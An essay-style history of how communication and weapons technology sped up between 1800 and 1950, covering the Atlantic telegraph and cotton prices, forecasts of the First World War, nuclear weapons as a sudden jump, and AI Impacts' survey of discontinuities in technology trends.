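| Event | Year | Days until the report | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Nile | 1798 | 62 | 1.4 |
| Earthquake in Kutch, India | 1819 | 153 | 1.1 |
| Massacre in Delhi | 1857 | 46 | 3.8 |
| Assassination of Lincoln | 1865 | 13 | 12 |
| Assassination of Alexander II, St Petersburg | 1881 | 0.46 | 119 |
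| Nobi earthquake, Japan | 1891 | 1 | 246 |

Clark credits the telegraph with making news travel nearly 100 times faster. But the delay in news between India and Britain had already fallen from 153 days to 46 before the telegraph reached India. Faster ships and better routes saved more than 100 days, with some help by 1857 from telegraph lines in Europe. These figures support the argument in *Shrinking the world* (Kaukiainen, 2001) against the common belief that little changed before the electric telegraph. By 1870, the telegraph linked India to Britain and delivered a message in a day. The earlier changes saved more days, but the telegraph cut the delay by a larger factor, 46 compared with a little over three.

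News also traveled only as fast as the slowest link in its route. The *Times* took 12 days to report the death of Maximilian, the Habsburg emperor of Mexico, in 1867, a year after a cable had begun carrying messages across the Atlantic in about a day. Most of the delay must have come from getting the news out of Mexico. The table's figures for 1881 and 1891 probably understate the telegraph's speed, because a daily newspaper can hardly report anything in less than half a day.

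### The Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866

The Atlantic was the most valuable gap in the telegraph network to close, and the hardest. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led five attempts over almost ten years. In 1857 the cable snapped and sank. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports that a cable worked in August 1858, and that New York celebrated with fireworks that set fire to City Hall.

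Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to the American president took 16 hours to send by transatlantic cable, a rate of about six words an hour. At this rate, a message of 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as a steamship needed for the crossing. Grace points out that anything longer would have arrived sooner by sea. The threshold would have been little more than 1,000 words for a steamer that crossed in seven days, and about 2,200 for one that took fifteen. For a 25-word note, the cable cut the delay from more than a week to about four hours.

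The cable was slow because it was long and lay in seawater. Its copper core and the seawater, separated by a layer of insulation, stored electric charge. This spread each pulse into a long, weak swell that ran into the next one, so operators had to leave long gaps between signals. The spreading grows with the square of the cable's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. The company's electrician tried to force signals through with very high voltage, which probably helped destroy the insulation.

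Accounts differ on how long the cable lasted. The economist Claudia Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, gives three weeks, Grace about a month and AI Impacts six weeks. The signals faded before they stopped, which may explain the disagreement. Some newspapers began to suspect the connection had never worked, and the *Boston Courier* asked whether the cable had been a "humbug".

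Field needed years to find support for another attempt. In 1865 the *Great Eastern*, by far the largest ship in the world, laid more than 1,000 miles of a much heavier cable before the cable broke and its end sank in deep water. Field formed a new company and tried again the next summer. On 28 July 1866, to general surprise, the Queen's congratulations reached the president, over a cable that kept working. The crew then went back for the cable lost in 1865, hooked it from the seabed and joined a new length to it. Make Tech Easier reports that it was in use by September. Grace suggests that Field's persistence alone may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years.

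The 1866 cable carried about eight words a minute, nearly 80 times as many as its predecessor. A ship could deliver a message sooner only if the message was longer than 100,000 words. Commercial news still took about a day, because clerks at several stations had to receive and resend each message. According to Gale, James Gordon Bennett and his son, who ran the *New York Herald*, were among the first newspaper owners to see that they could sell this speed to readers.

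### What faster news did to the price of cotton

Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool, where they sold it to the agents of British mills. When buying, they had to guess what Liverpool would pay when the cotton arrived. Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, the latest Liverpool price available in New York was about ten days old.

In *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018), an article for the LSE Business Review, Steinwender describes how the price of cotton in Liverpool shot up on 30 September 1865 because the mills wanted more. The New York price rose only after a steamship brought the news on 9 October and merchants rushed to buy cotton for export.

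To measure the cable's effect, Steinwender collected daily prices for a single grade of cotton from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*. Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the connection to a year after it. For each day she also recorded exports, freight charges and the age of the latest news from across the Atlantic. The cable suits such a study because merchants could not have planned around its starting date, which depended on weather and luck at sea.

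After the cable opened, the average age of the news fell from 10 working days to 1.3. The gap between the two prices fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence per pound of cotton. Its variance, a measure of how widely it varied from day to day, fell by 93%. Average daily exports rose from 460 bales to 632. Exports also varied more, because merchants could now respond to changes in demand they would previously have missed.

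The American Civil War complicates the comparison of cotton prices before and after the cable. It ended only three months before the data begin, and cotton production was still about half its pre-war level. Steinwender notes that the harvests in her two years were similar in size, and finds the same fall in the price gap after allowing for the supply of cotton, transport costs and a month when exporting was unprofitable. Her best evidence comes from delays in the news, which occurred when bad weather slowed steamships or the cable broke down. The price gap became about 23% more volatile for each extra day the news took to arrive. This pattern also holds within the periods before and after the cable, so the war is an unlikely explanation. An earlier study of wheat by Ejrnæs and Persson also found that price changes crossed the Atlantic faster after the telegraph, but a 15-year gap in its data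 makes the cable's effect harder to isolate.

Steinwender estimates that better information was worth 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. Three-quarters of this came from sending cotton at the right time rather than sending more of it. That is a large gain for one trade from one cable, but merchants could make it only once, because no later invention could save another nine days when the news was already only a day old.

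### Telephone and radio

The telegraph required trained operators at both ends and suited short messages. The telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell patented in 1876, let people talk to each other directly, but at first only over limited distances. A voice signal fades along a wire, and engineers could not yet amplify it well. New York and San Francisco had no telephone connection until 1915. Radio needed no wire, so ships could send and receive messages far from land, and from the 1920s a single speaker could address millions of listeners at once.

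By 1950, distance hardly delayed a message, but long-distance telegrams and telephone calls were still expensive. Telephone calls between New York and London began in 1927, by radio, at $75 for three minutes. Capacity remained small even after engineers laid telephone cables across the Atlantic in the 1950s. *Fletcher in the Information Age* describes a time when the transatlantic cable could carry just 138 calls. People in business wrote a letter if a matter could wait, sent a telegram if it could not, and telephoned only as a last resort.

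### How fast the speed-up was

A mail coach in 1840 averaged about 10 miles per hour, and the fastest jets in 1950 flew at more than 600. This 60-fold increase over 110 years means top speed grew by an average of only 3.8% a year and took almost 19 years to double. Even that rate overstates how much travel sped up, because trains already ran at 30 miles per hour in 1840 and only military pilots travelled at 600 in 1950. Starting from trains gives a 20-fold increase, or 2.8% a year.

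| Measure | Start | End | Increase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top travel speed | 10 mph, 1840 | 600 mph, 1950 | 60-fold | 3.8% |
| Top speed of Atlantic liners | 10 mph, 1838 | 29 mph, 1907 | 2.9-fold | 1.6% |
| News to London from Asia | 1.1 mph, 1819 | 246 mph, 1891 | 220-fold | 7.8% |

These rates are much lower than Moore's law, which amounts to about 41% a year if the number of transistors doubles every two years, but much higher than earlier rates. From Roman Egypt to the Battle of the Nile, the speed of long-distance news rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 miles per hour, or roughly 0.02% a year. The speed of travel and news easily passes the break-in-growth test. The growth does not appear hyperbolic, however, because the percentage rate did not keep rising as speeds increased. The averages also hide long periods without change and sudden jumps when one kind of vehicle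 or signal replaced another.

### Platt's plateau

In Platt (1965), *The Step to Man*, an article in *Science*, the biophysicist John Platt proposed that humanity was in the middle of a single great transition, like adolescence. He argued that many measures of technology were already past the midpoint of an S-curve and that the steep part was nearly over. He thought the generation then alive might be living through the fastest change in the history of the species, past or future. He still held this view in December 1972, when he told the journalist Willem Oltmans that the transformation was unique and greater than ten industrial revolutions and Protestant reformations together (Oltmans 1974, *On Growth*).

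Platt supported the claim field by field, with a different period for each.

| Field | Gain that Platt reported | What he expected next | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | From 60–70 mph to 600 mph in about a century | No new vehicle as revolutionary as the train, car or aeroplane | Airliners fly at about the same speed |
| Communication | Sight and sound around the world within two seconds | Little except larger networks | Delays are a fraction of a second, and capacity has grown enormously |
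| Particle accelerators | 100,000-fold in 35 years | A slowdown, because of cost | Beam energy has risen about 200-fold in 60 years |
| Computers | Roughly 100,000-fold in 20 years | Another 10- to 100-fold in sight | More than a billion-fold |

He was largely right about travel. Chicago Boyz's *Stalling Progress in Aviation* compares how far a passenger could fly in six hours. The distance grew greatly between the DC-3 of 1940 and the Lockheed Constellation of 1950, and even more with the Boeing 707 of 1960. It grew only slightly over the next thirty years and not at all in the 25 years after that. If top speed had kept rising at 3.8% a year from 600 miles per hour in 1950, it would now be about 10,000 miles per hour. Astronauts have travelled faster than that since the 1960s, but commercial passengers still cannot.

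Platt's explanation was that people had run out of faster ways to travel. He wrote that people leave the ground for the air at around 100 miles per hour and are in orbit at 17,000. The first figure was already out of date, because Japan had opened a railway with trains running at 130 miles per hour in October 1964, a month after his original lecture. Chinese trains now reach 217. The 600 miles per hour of airliners was not a physical limit either, since Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003. But Concorde burned too much fuel, its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land, and too few passengers would pay for the extra speed.

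Platt's better argument was about the value of the time saved. Going around the world had once taken months, and by 1965 people could reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day. Platt doubted that cutting the journey to six hours, or even one, could make as great a difference again. The same reasoning applies to news. The blog Memex extends Clark's table to the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, which someone reported in English on Twitter within about seven minutes. If a Londoner read the post a minute later, the delay had fallen 180-fold since the Japanese earthquake of 1891. That is a slightly larger ratio than the fall from 153 days to one between 1819 and 1891. But the earlier improvement brought news five months sooner, and the later one less than a day sooner. A chart of growth rates would show the two as roughly equal, though the first surely did more to change how people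 governed and traded.

Platt's mistake was to treat speed as the main thing that could improve. He thought that once pictures and sound could cross the world in two seconds, there was little left to do but extend the networks. Extending them took transatlantic communication from 138 telephone calls to the internet. Transport had no comparable way to keep growing. Kevin Kelly observes on The Technium that energy-based technologies, such as transport, generally double far more slowly than information-based ones. After hearing a talk about extending the curve of human speed towards interstellar travel, he bet against anyone reaching the speed of light this century.

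Platt's largest error was about computers. He found it hard to see how even a dramatic increase in their power could change people's lives as much as the machines of 1965 already had. He was right that signals inside a computer cannot move faster than light, and that designers were getting close to that limit. But designers then made the parts much smaller, so signals had less distance to cover, and later ran thousands of processors in parallel.

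## Mechanised war and the attempts to foresee it

The trains and telegraph wires that carried passengers and cotton prices also carried armies and their orders. War is a good test of the prediction horizon because so many people tried to foresee it. General staffs spent years planning the next European war, and novelists made money from stories about it. From August 1914, their predictions could be compared with the real war.

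### Trains, rifles and guns

An army on foot shrinks as it advances. According to the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch, in *Is War Now Impossible?*, Napoleon entered Russia in 1812 with 400,000 men and reached Moscow with 130,000, although he had fought only one battle on the way. Railways let governments bring much larger armies to a frontier, with the men still fresh. Most of the soldiers were reservists who had finished their military service and gone home. To mobilise, a government called them up, equipped them and put each unit on a particular train at a particular hour. In August 1914, German troop trains crossed the Rhine at Cologne about every ten minutes for two weeks. According to The National Archives in London, planners assumed that the country that finished mobilising first would strike first, and might win before its enemy was ready. Even Britain, with its small army, had prepared secretly.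 *A fruitful collaboration* quotes a writer who correctly guessed that the North Eastern Railway kept a secret mobilisation timetable.

Soldiers still walked once they were past the last railway station. This helped defenders, who could bring up reserves by train while the attackers crossed broken ground on foot.

New weapons helped defenders even more. Bloch compared the rifles of 1899 with those of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. A magazine let a soldier fire half a dozen bullets without reloading, so he could shoot twelve times as fast. With smokeless powder, smoke no longer gave away his position. His bullets were smaller, so he could carry 170 of them, compared with 84 in 1877. They also flew faster and straighter. In 1870, a soldier aiming at a distant man had to fire upwards, and his bullet was dangerous only near the place where it came down. The new bullet could hit anyone along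 its path for a mile or more. Bloch concluded that the rifle had become five times as deadly, and The Spectator saw no reason to doubt him.

Artillery had improved too. Shells now burst into 240 pieces, up from 19 to 30 in 1870. Bloch put the overall improvement at 12 to 15 times, but he also cited experts who thought French artillery had become 116 times as deadly, so these totals were little better than guesses. His most useful estimate was that if 400 men attacked 100 men in a trench, the defenders could hit 336 of the attackers as they crossed the last 300 yards.

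### Scoring Bloch's forecast

Bloch published his conclusions in six volumes in 1898. He expected armies to attack in the old way, suffer terrible losses and then dig in. Neither side would be able to reach the other, and the war would go on until their countries ran out of food and money.

| Bloch's forecast | What happened in 1914–18 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone digs in, and frontal attacks fail | Trench lines in France and Belgium hardly moved from late 1914 to early 1918 | Right in the west, less so in the east |
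| The war lasts at least two years | It lasted more than four | Right |
| Ten million men take up arms | Armies passed that number within months, and about 65 million men served in all | Right at first, then far too low |
| The rifle dominates the battlefield | Artillery caused most of the casualties | Wrong |
| Hunger decides the war | Hunger weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary, but the Allies also beat the German army in battle | Half right |
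| Governments cannot pay for a long war | They borrowed, printed money and kept fighting | Wrong |
| Neither side can win by force of arms | The Allies broke through in 1918 | Wrong |
| War brings social revolution | Revolutions overthrew the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies | Right for those three, wrong for Britain and France |
| Russia is practically invulnerable | Russia was the first great power to collapse | Wrong |
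| The wounded get almost no care, and disease kills more men than battle | Armies built large hospital systems, and on the Western Front weapons killed far more men than disease | Wrong |
| No government starts a war before the harvest is in | The war began during the harvest | Wrong |

In a wartime article that The Saturday Evening Post reprinted as *H.G. Wells' Predictions of War*, the novelist H. G. Wells said Bloch had seemed completely discredited in August 1914, when the armies were moving fast, and completely justified by December. Someone judging him in late 1918, after the front had started moving again, would have reached a different verdict again.

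Bloch's mistake about Russia is the most interesting one, because he knew most of what he needed to get it right. He said that hunger would first hit the industrial districts, where socialists were strongest, and that armies would take over the railways that brought in the food. In early 1917, strikes and protests over bread in Petrograd, the Russian capital, set off the revolution. Bloch had thought Russia safe because it exported so much grain, but the grain was in the countryside, and the overloaded railways could not get enough of it to the cities.

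Bloch's best-known claim was that a great war had become impossible. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* counts this as his great error, because governments went to war anyway. But when his interviewer pressed him, Bloch said that nations could still start such a war, though only "at the price of suicide". The war did destroy the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires. Britain and France suffered terrible losses but survived, and ended the war with more colonies. So his claim that war would be suicide was true of about half the great powers that fought.

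### The officers who expected to attack

Bloch presented his case to British officers in London in 1901, and History Today reports their replies. Colonel F. J. Graves complained that Bloch had "simply wiped the floor with us cavalry" and said cavalry had a great future. Major General Sir J. F. Maurice, who chaired the meeting, thought artillery could still do its job, since shutting men up "like rats in a hole" was about as good as killing them. In 1906, a brigadier general who wanted much more cavalry admitted to "a predilection for the lance".

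These officers knew how deadly the last few hundred yards had become. They concluded that armies should attack harder, with more guns and better-trained men, and recent evidence supported them. Japan had beaten Russia in 1904–05 with frontal assaults, and a British artillery captain wrote afterwards that the offensive had succeeded every time. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart later used the same war to argue the opposite, because it had already shown what machine guns, trenches and barbed wire could do. But he wrote after 1918, when it was much easier to see which facts had mattered.

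French generals were the most confident. They expected a short war and were sure of winning it (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *New Light on 1914?*, 2017). On 30 July 1914, General Édouard de Castelnau, formerly the army's second-highest officer, wrote that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. Three weeks later, French infantry attacked along the frontier. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone, more than on any other day in the country's history.

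Gulf News' *Mayhem through the centuries* reviews the strategist Lawrence Freedman's history of war forecasts. Freedman finds that forecasters often expect a surprise knockout blow and think too little about what happens if it fails.

### July 1914 and the railway timetables

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Within six weeks, most of Europe was at war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the railway timetables. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Most of the German army would defeat France first and then take trains east to face the Russians. If Russia mobilised while Germany waited, Germany would have less time to defeat France. So when Russia began mobilising, German generals insisted on doing the same, and their plan called for invading Belgium almost as soon as mobilisation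 began.

The telegrams of the final week seem to support Taylor. On 24 and 25 July, Russia decided to prepare secretly for war. German intelligence noticed, and on 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that Germany's position was getting worse every day. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement with Serbia. Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day. On 31 July, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, offered to stand aside if France and Russia refused a reasonable German proposal. The historian Luigi Albertini thought that news of Russia's mobilisation had probably reached Berlin before Grey even drafted this message.

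However, Albertini blamed Grey for the delay because the same offer might have worked a week earlier. Ministers took days to decide what to say in telegrams that could cross Europe in hours.

They could also still stop the trains. On the evening of 29 July, after a telegram from the German emperor, the Tsar cancelled an order for general mobilisation, and did not reissue it until the next afternoon. On 1 August, the emperor asked Moltke to send the whole army east instead of west. Moltke said it was impossible, but the general in charge of the railways later wrote a book to prove that he could have done it. The historian Paul Ham likewise writes in *War by train timetable* that stopping the trains was difficult but not technically impossible.

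Other objections concern motives. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* suggests that the alliances caused the war and the railways only speeded it up. The political scientist Dale Copeland, a contributor to Jervis and colleagues, argues that German leaders preferred a European war in 1914 to any likely settlement because they feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. In his view, it therefore matters little who mobilised first. The historian Marc Trachtenberg replies that some French and Russian leaders thought similarly. On 6 August, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote that the worst thing that could happen was for Germany to accept an American offer to mediate.

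Trachtenberg also doubts that mobilisation simply interrupted a promising negotiation. The governments became interested in a compromise only because the military preparations made war look real, and even then he finds it astonishing how little thought any of them gave to its terms. This seems the strongest objection to Taylor's argument. The timetables left less room for second thoughts because they made each day of delay risky, but more time would have helped only if the governments had wanted to use it.

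### Tanks and aircraft

Clarke, a historian of war fiction, lists what Bloch failed to foresee, including aeroplanes, armoured vehicles, massed artillery bombardments and poison gas. Some of these deepened the stalemate, and others helped to end it.

Early aircraft were most important in war as observation posts for the artillery. Gunners had learned to hit targets they could not see, by calculating the direction and range and then correcting their aim when an observer told them where the shells fell. An observer in an aeroplane could report where shells fell miles behind the enemy's front line.

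The tank was developed to counter the machine gun. Its armour stopped bullets, and its tracks spread its weight so that it could cross mud and trenches and crush barbed wire. The first British tanks, in September 1916, weighed about 28 tons, moved at less than 4 miles per hour and often broke down. On 8 August 1918, the British attacked near Amiens with more than 400 tanks, and by the fifth day only six were fit to fight. Tanks could help an army break through a line, but not yet advance far beyond it. In 1940 German tanks, which were faster and had radios, helped to defeat France in six weeks, the kind of quick victory that planners had expected in 1914.

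Bombers had also become much larger by then. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 279 American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of bombs on Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

### Wells's atomic bombs

In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) imagined atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. He had read about radium in a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and knew that atoms held far more energy than coal or gunpowder. In the novel's second chapter, airmen carry bombs made of an invented element, Carolinum. Wells called it a "continuing explosive" because it went on exploding for weeks.

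Wells was right about the general idea, and he guessed correctly that aircraft would carry the bombs. He was wrong about the mechanism, because a real atomic bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. He set his war in 1956, eleven years too late. He also expected the horror to persuade the world's rulers to give up their separate states and form a world government, but there are many more sovereign states now than in 1914.

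Wells reviewed his predictions in a 1921 preface. He was pleased to have foreseen the alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary, the invasion through the Low Countries and the arrival of a British army. But he admitted that he had been wrong far more often than right, and called himself "rather a slow prophet". Military aeroplanes had arrived about twenty years before the date he gave in an earlier book. In 1921 he still thought atomic energy might not come until 1956, or even 2056.

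Experts did no better. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon afterwards the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### Why nuclear weapons came as a jump

Grace measures the strength of explosives per unit weight, relative to TNT. On this scale, they rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised the figure to about 4,500, equivalent to about eleven more doublings at once.

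Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each split, or fission, releases tens of millions of times as much energy as rearranging a bond. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four and a half tonnes, but almost all of its energy came from splitting about one kilogram of plutonium.

The other reason for the jump is that a chain reaction has a threshold. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, and each neutron may split another nucleus, be absorbed harmlessly, or escape from the material. If each fission causes k more on average, a single fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, but if k is 2, it can split a kilogram of uranium in about 80 generations, which take less than a millionth of a second.

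The size of the lump affects k because neutrons escape through its surface, while fissions happen throughout its volume. Doubling the radius of a ball gives it four times the surface but eight times the volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass, the amount at which k reaches 1, is about 50 kilograms for a bare ball of bomb-grade uranium and about 10 for plutonium. Compressing the metal or surrounding it with a neutron reflector reduces the critical mass. Half a critical mass would not produce a nuclear explosion, so engineers could not work their way up from chemical explosives through a series of slightly better bombs.

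This is literally runaway feedback, but it ends almost immediately. The heat blows the material apart, so neutrons escape more easily and k falls below 1 again.

Grace points to two more causes of the jump. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building one on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project to build it.

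The damage a war could do to a city changed less suddenly. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly as many people as the raid on Tokyo five months earlier. But the Hiroshima attack took one bomber instead of 279, so the same air force could now destroy hundreds of cities.

### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it gained less from them than one might expect. It had about nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and bombers needed bases near the Soviet Union to deliver them. The Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and the monopoly did not stop it from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

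General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Some of the project's physicists said about five. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Spies had supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but even without them, Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon would work, which was the most important thing to know.

The American lead in nuclear weapons did not make it much easier to invent the next weapon or to stop a rival from building its own bomb. To keep its monopoly, the United States would probably have had to attack the Soviet Union or force it to accept inspections, and it did neither. Once each side could destroy the other's main cities, extra bombs were worth much less than the first few.

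The Soviet Union even went ahead in one respect when it successfully tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957. According to Grace, such missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Ham compares the first troop train of 1914 to the nuclear button, except that the train brought war within days and the button would bring it almost at once. Governments that had struggled to think clearly in a week might now have less than half an hour to do so.

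### How far ahead people could see

Bloch foresaw the trenches about sixteen years ahead because the weapons that made them necessary already existed. He mostly had to believe the weapons' test results and do some arithmetic. Wells's 1914 novel described atomic bombs about thirty years ahead, but even if generals had believed it then, they could have done almost nothing with it, because nobody knew how to release the energy in atoms.

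That changed quickly after chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a short memorandum for the British government. Their estimate of the critical mass was far too low, but they described how to build a bomb, warned of its radiation and said there was no real defence against it except the threat to use one in return. This was the basic idea of nuclear deterrence, five years before any bomb was tested. Useful detailed forecasts of nuclear weapons became possible only about six years before the first test, after a discovery whose timing nobody had been able to predict.

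Wintjes (2023), in *‘They got it all wrong!’*, argues that even the general public had a fair idea of what was coming in 1914. In Louis Tracy's *The Final War*, a magazine serial of 1896, more than 200,000 men attack after a long bombardment. Machine guns and rifles hit 15,000 of them within half an hour, and the army loses nearly 50,000 by evening. The British army lost about 57,000 on the first day of the Somme in 1916. But in Tracy's story cavalry also capture the German emperor, who then changes sides. One survey counts 321 works of this kind before 1914. With so many stories, some were bound to come close, and a reader in 1913 had no reliable way to tell which scenes to believe.

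Jervis and colleagues cite research suggesting that Moltke and others around him understood what a European war would be like. Yet they made no systematic preparations for a long one, and they accepted war because they expected to be weaker later.

The strong version of the prediction horizon, on which nobody can know anything about what lies beyond it, therefore fails for this period. The mild version holds, but how far ahead people could see depended on the question. They could foresee the effects of existing weapons a decade or two ahead, and those of undiscovered physics only in outline. Governments' actions were often hard to predict even a week ahead. Admiral Sir E. R. Fremantle came closest to foreseeing them, at Bloch's lecture in 1901. He refused to believe that weapons would end war until someone invented one that could destroy whole armies, like vril, a force in a Victorian novel.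 Since 1949, when two rival powers first had such a weapon, nuclear-armed states have fought border clashes and wars through allies, but never an all-out war with each other.

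## Counting sudden jumps in the record of technology

The first nuclear weapons raised the power of explosives by about eleven doublings at once, while top travel speed between 1840 and 1950 took almost 19 years to double. AI Impacts examined 37 trends (38 by a second count in the same write-up), from the height of buildings to the price of books, to find out how often technology makes sudden jumps like the one in explosives, as a rough guide to whether AI might make one. Grace summarized the results in 2020.

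### Measuring a jump in years

For each trend, the researchers ordered the records by date. At every new record, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and worked out when it would have reached the new level. The size of the jump is the number of years between that date and the date the record was actually set.

For example, the capacity of the Royal Navy's largest ship doubled in about 150 years, from 1,883 tons in 1701 to 3,759 tons in 1852. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, had a capacity of 22,990 tons. That is about six times the 1852 figure, or 2.6 doublings, which would have taken nearly 400 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) fits the earlier trend slightly differently and gets 416 years.

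The same improvement represents more years of progress in a slow field than in a fast one. A sudden doubling equals 35 years of progress at the earlier rate if growth had been 2% a year, but only two years for the number of transistors on a chip, which was already doubling every two years. To jump ahead by a century, the transistor count would have had to rise about a million-billion-fold at once. The lack of century-long jumps in computing is therefore weak evidence of how dramatic its progress has been.

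A jump counts as "robust" if Grace judges it to be clearly outside any plausible extension of the earlier trend. A noisy or patchy record can easily differ from a fitted curve by ten years, so a jump in such a record has to be larger to qualify. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than 100 years.

| Event | Year | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | About 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres |
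| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship, about sixfold |
| First Atlantic cable | 1858 | Time to send a short message, from over a week to hours |
| Second Atlantic cable | 1866 | Time to send a short message, from hours to minutes |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Height of a projectile, from about 1 mile to 25 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing, about fourfold |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span, almost doubled |
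| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit weight, over 2,000-fold |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York, from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance, from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero |

Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the armoured warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956, some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009. Another 48 events departed from their trends by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much. Grace expected to find errors in the details, but would have been surprised if the robust list gained or lost more than three entries.

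### Was 1840–1950 special?

Seven of the ten large jumps fall between 1840 and 1950. This is weaker evidence that the period was unusual than it appears, because it partly reflects the choice of trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the researchers mostly looked at cases that seemed likely to contain a jump, and offered a reward for suggestions. Three of their trends measure speed across the Atlantic, for messages, passengers and weapons, and these produced four of the ten large jumps, including three of the seven in this period.

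The Paris Gun shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the measure. The German army built it in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles. The previous record that Grace knew of, by another German gun, was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible earlier, but nobody had thought it worth building. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The Germans used it to frighten Parisians. Balloonists had risen more than five miles by 1862, so the jump looks much smaller if the comparison includes everything people had sent into the air.

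Large jumps were not clearly more common between 1840 and 1950 than afterwards. Seven of the nine large jumps since 1840 came before 1950, but if all nine had been spread at random between 1840 and 2020, at least seven would have come before 1950 about a quarter of the time. Counting large and moderate jumps together, there were nine in the 110 years before 1950 (0.8 per decade) and five in the 70 years after it (0.7 per decade).

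The contrast with the centuries before 1840 is sharper, since the only jump counted there is the pyramid. But old records are sparse, and a trend with one data point per century can hide jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, machines that separate cotton from its seeds, appear to have produced enormous jumps in the eighteenth century, but Grace did not trust the data enough to count them. So the study gives some reason to think that jumps became more common in the modern era, but almost no reason to think that they peaked before 1950.

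The count also suggests that sudden jumps are more likely in features of individual products, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, counting doubtful ones. All other trends averaged 0.7. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, with costs included, had none, but they were also the hardest to measure.

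### Why a smooth trend can produce a jump

The Atlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because aircraft, which had been getting faster since 1903, could finally fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross non-stop. Airspeed rose far more smoothly. Between 1903 and 1976 it had only one jump of more than ten years' progress, when the Fairey Delta 2 made a 19-year jump.

Missiles had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile's engines burn only at the start of its flight, and then it coasts. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its maximum range is v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must launch at about five kilometres per second, which gives an average ground speed of about 8,000 miles per hour. The first missile to cross the Atlantic was therefore bound to be much faster than any aeroplane, unless aeroplanes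 had reached that speed first.

Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and anyone could calculate how fast a rocket had to be to cross an ocean. Someone who watched only the record for Atlantic crossings would have had no warning.

### How long a jump was the *Great Eastern*?

The 416-year figure assumes that ships had been growing exponentially. AI Impacts also fitted a hyperbola, in which T is a ship's capacity and 1/T³ falls by the same amount each year. This is the equation dy/dt = gyᵠ with φ equal to 4. It fits the navy's ships well, since 1/T³ fell at nearly the same yearly rate from 1701 to 1804 as from 1804 to 1852. If that trend continues, 1/T³ reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts infinitely large ships.

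On this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early. But no ship in 1858, however large, could have been more than 11 years early, because the curve predicted ships of every possible size within the next 11 years. Measured by weight instead of capacity, the *Great Eastern* was 13 years early on the hyperbola and 407 years early on the exponential.

The size of a jump also depends on the measure. Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress*, looked at ship length and found a jump of about 40 years for the *Great Eastern*, which was 211 metres long, not quite twice as long as earlier ships. But a ship that is twice as long, wide and deep holds eight times as much, so a moderate jump in length can mean a much larger one in capacity.

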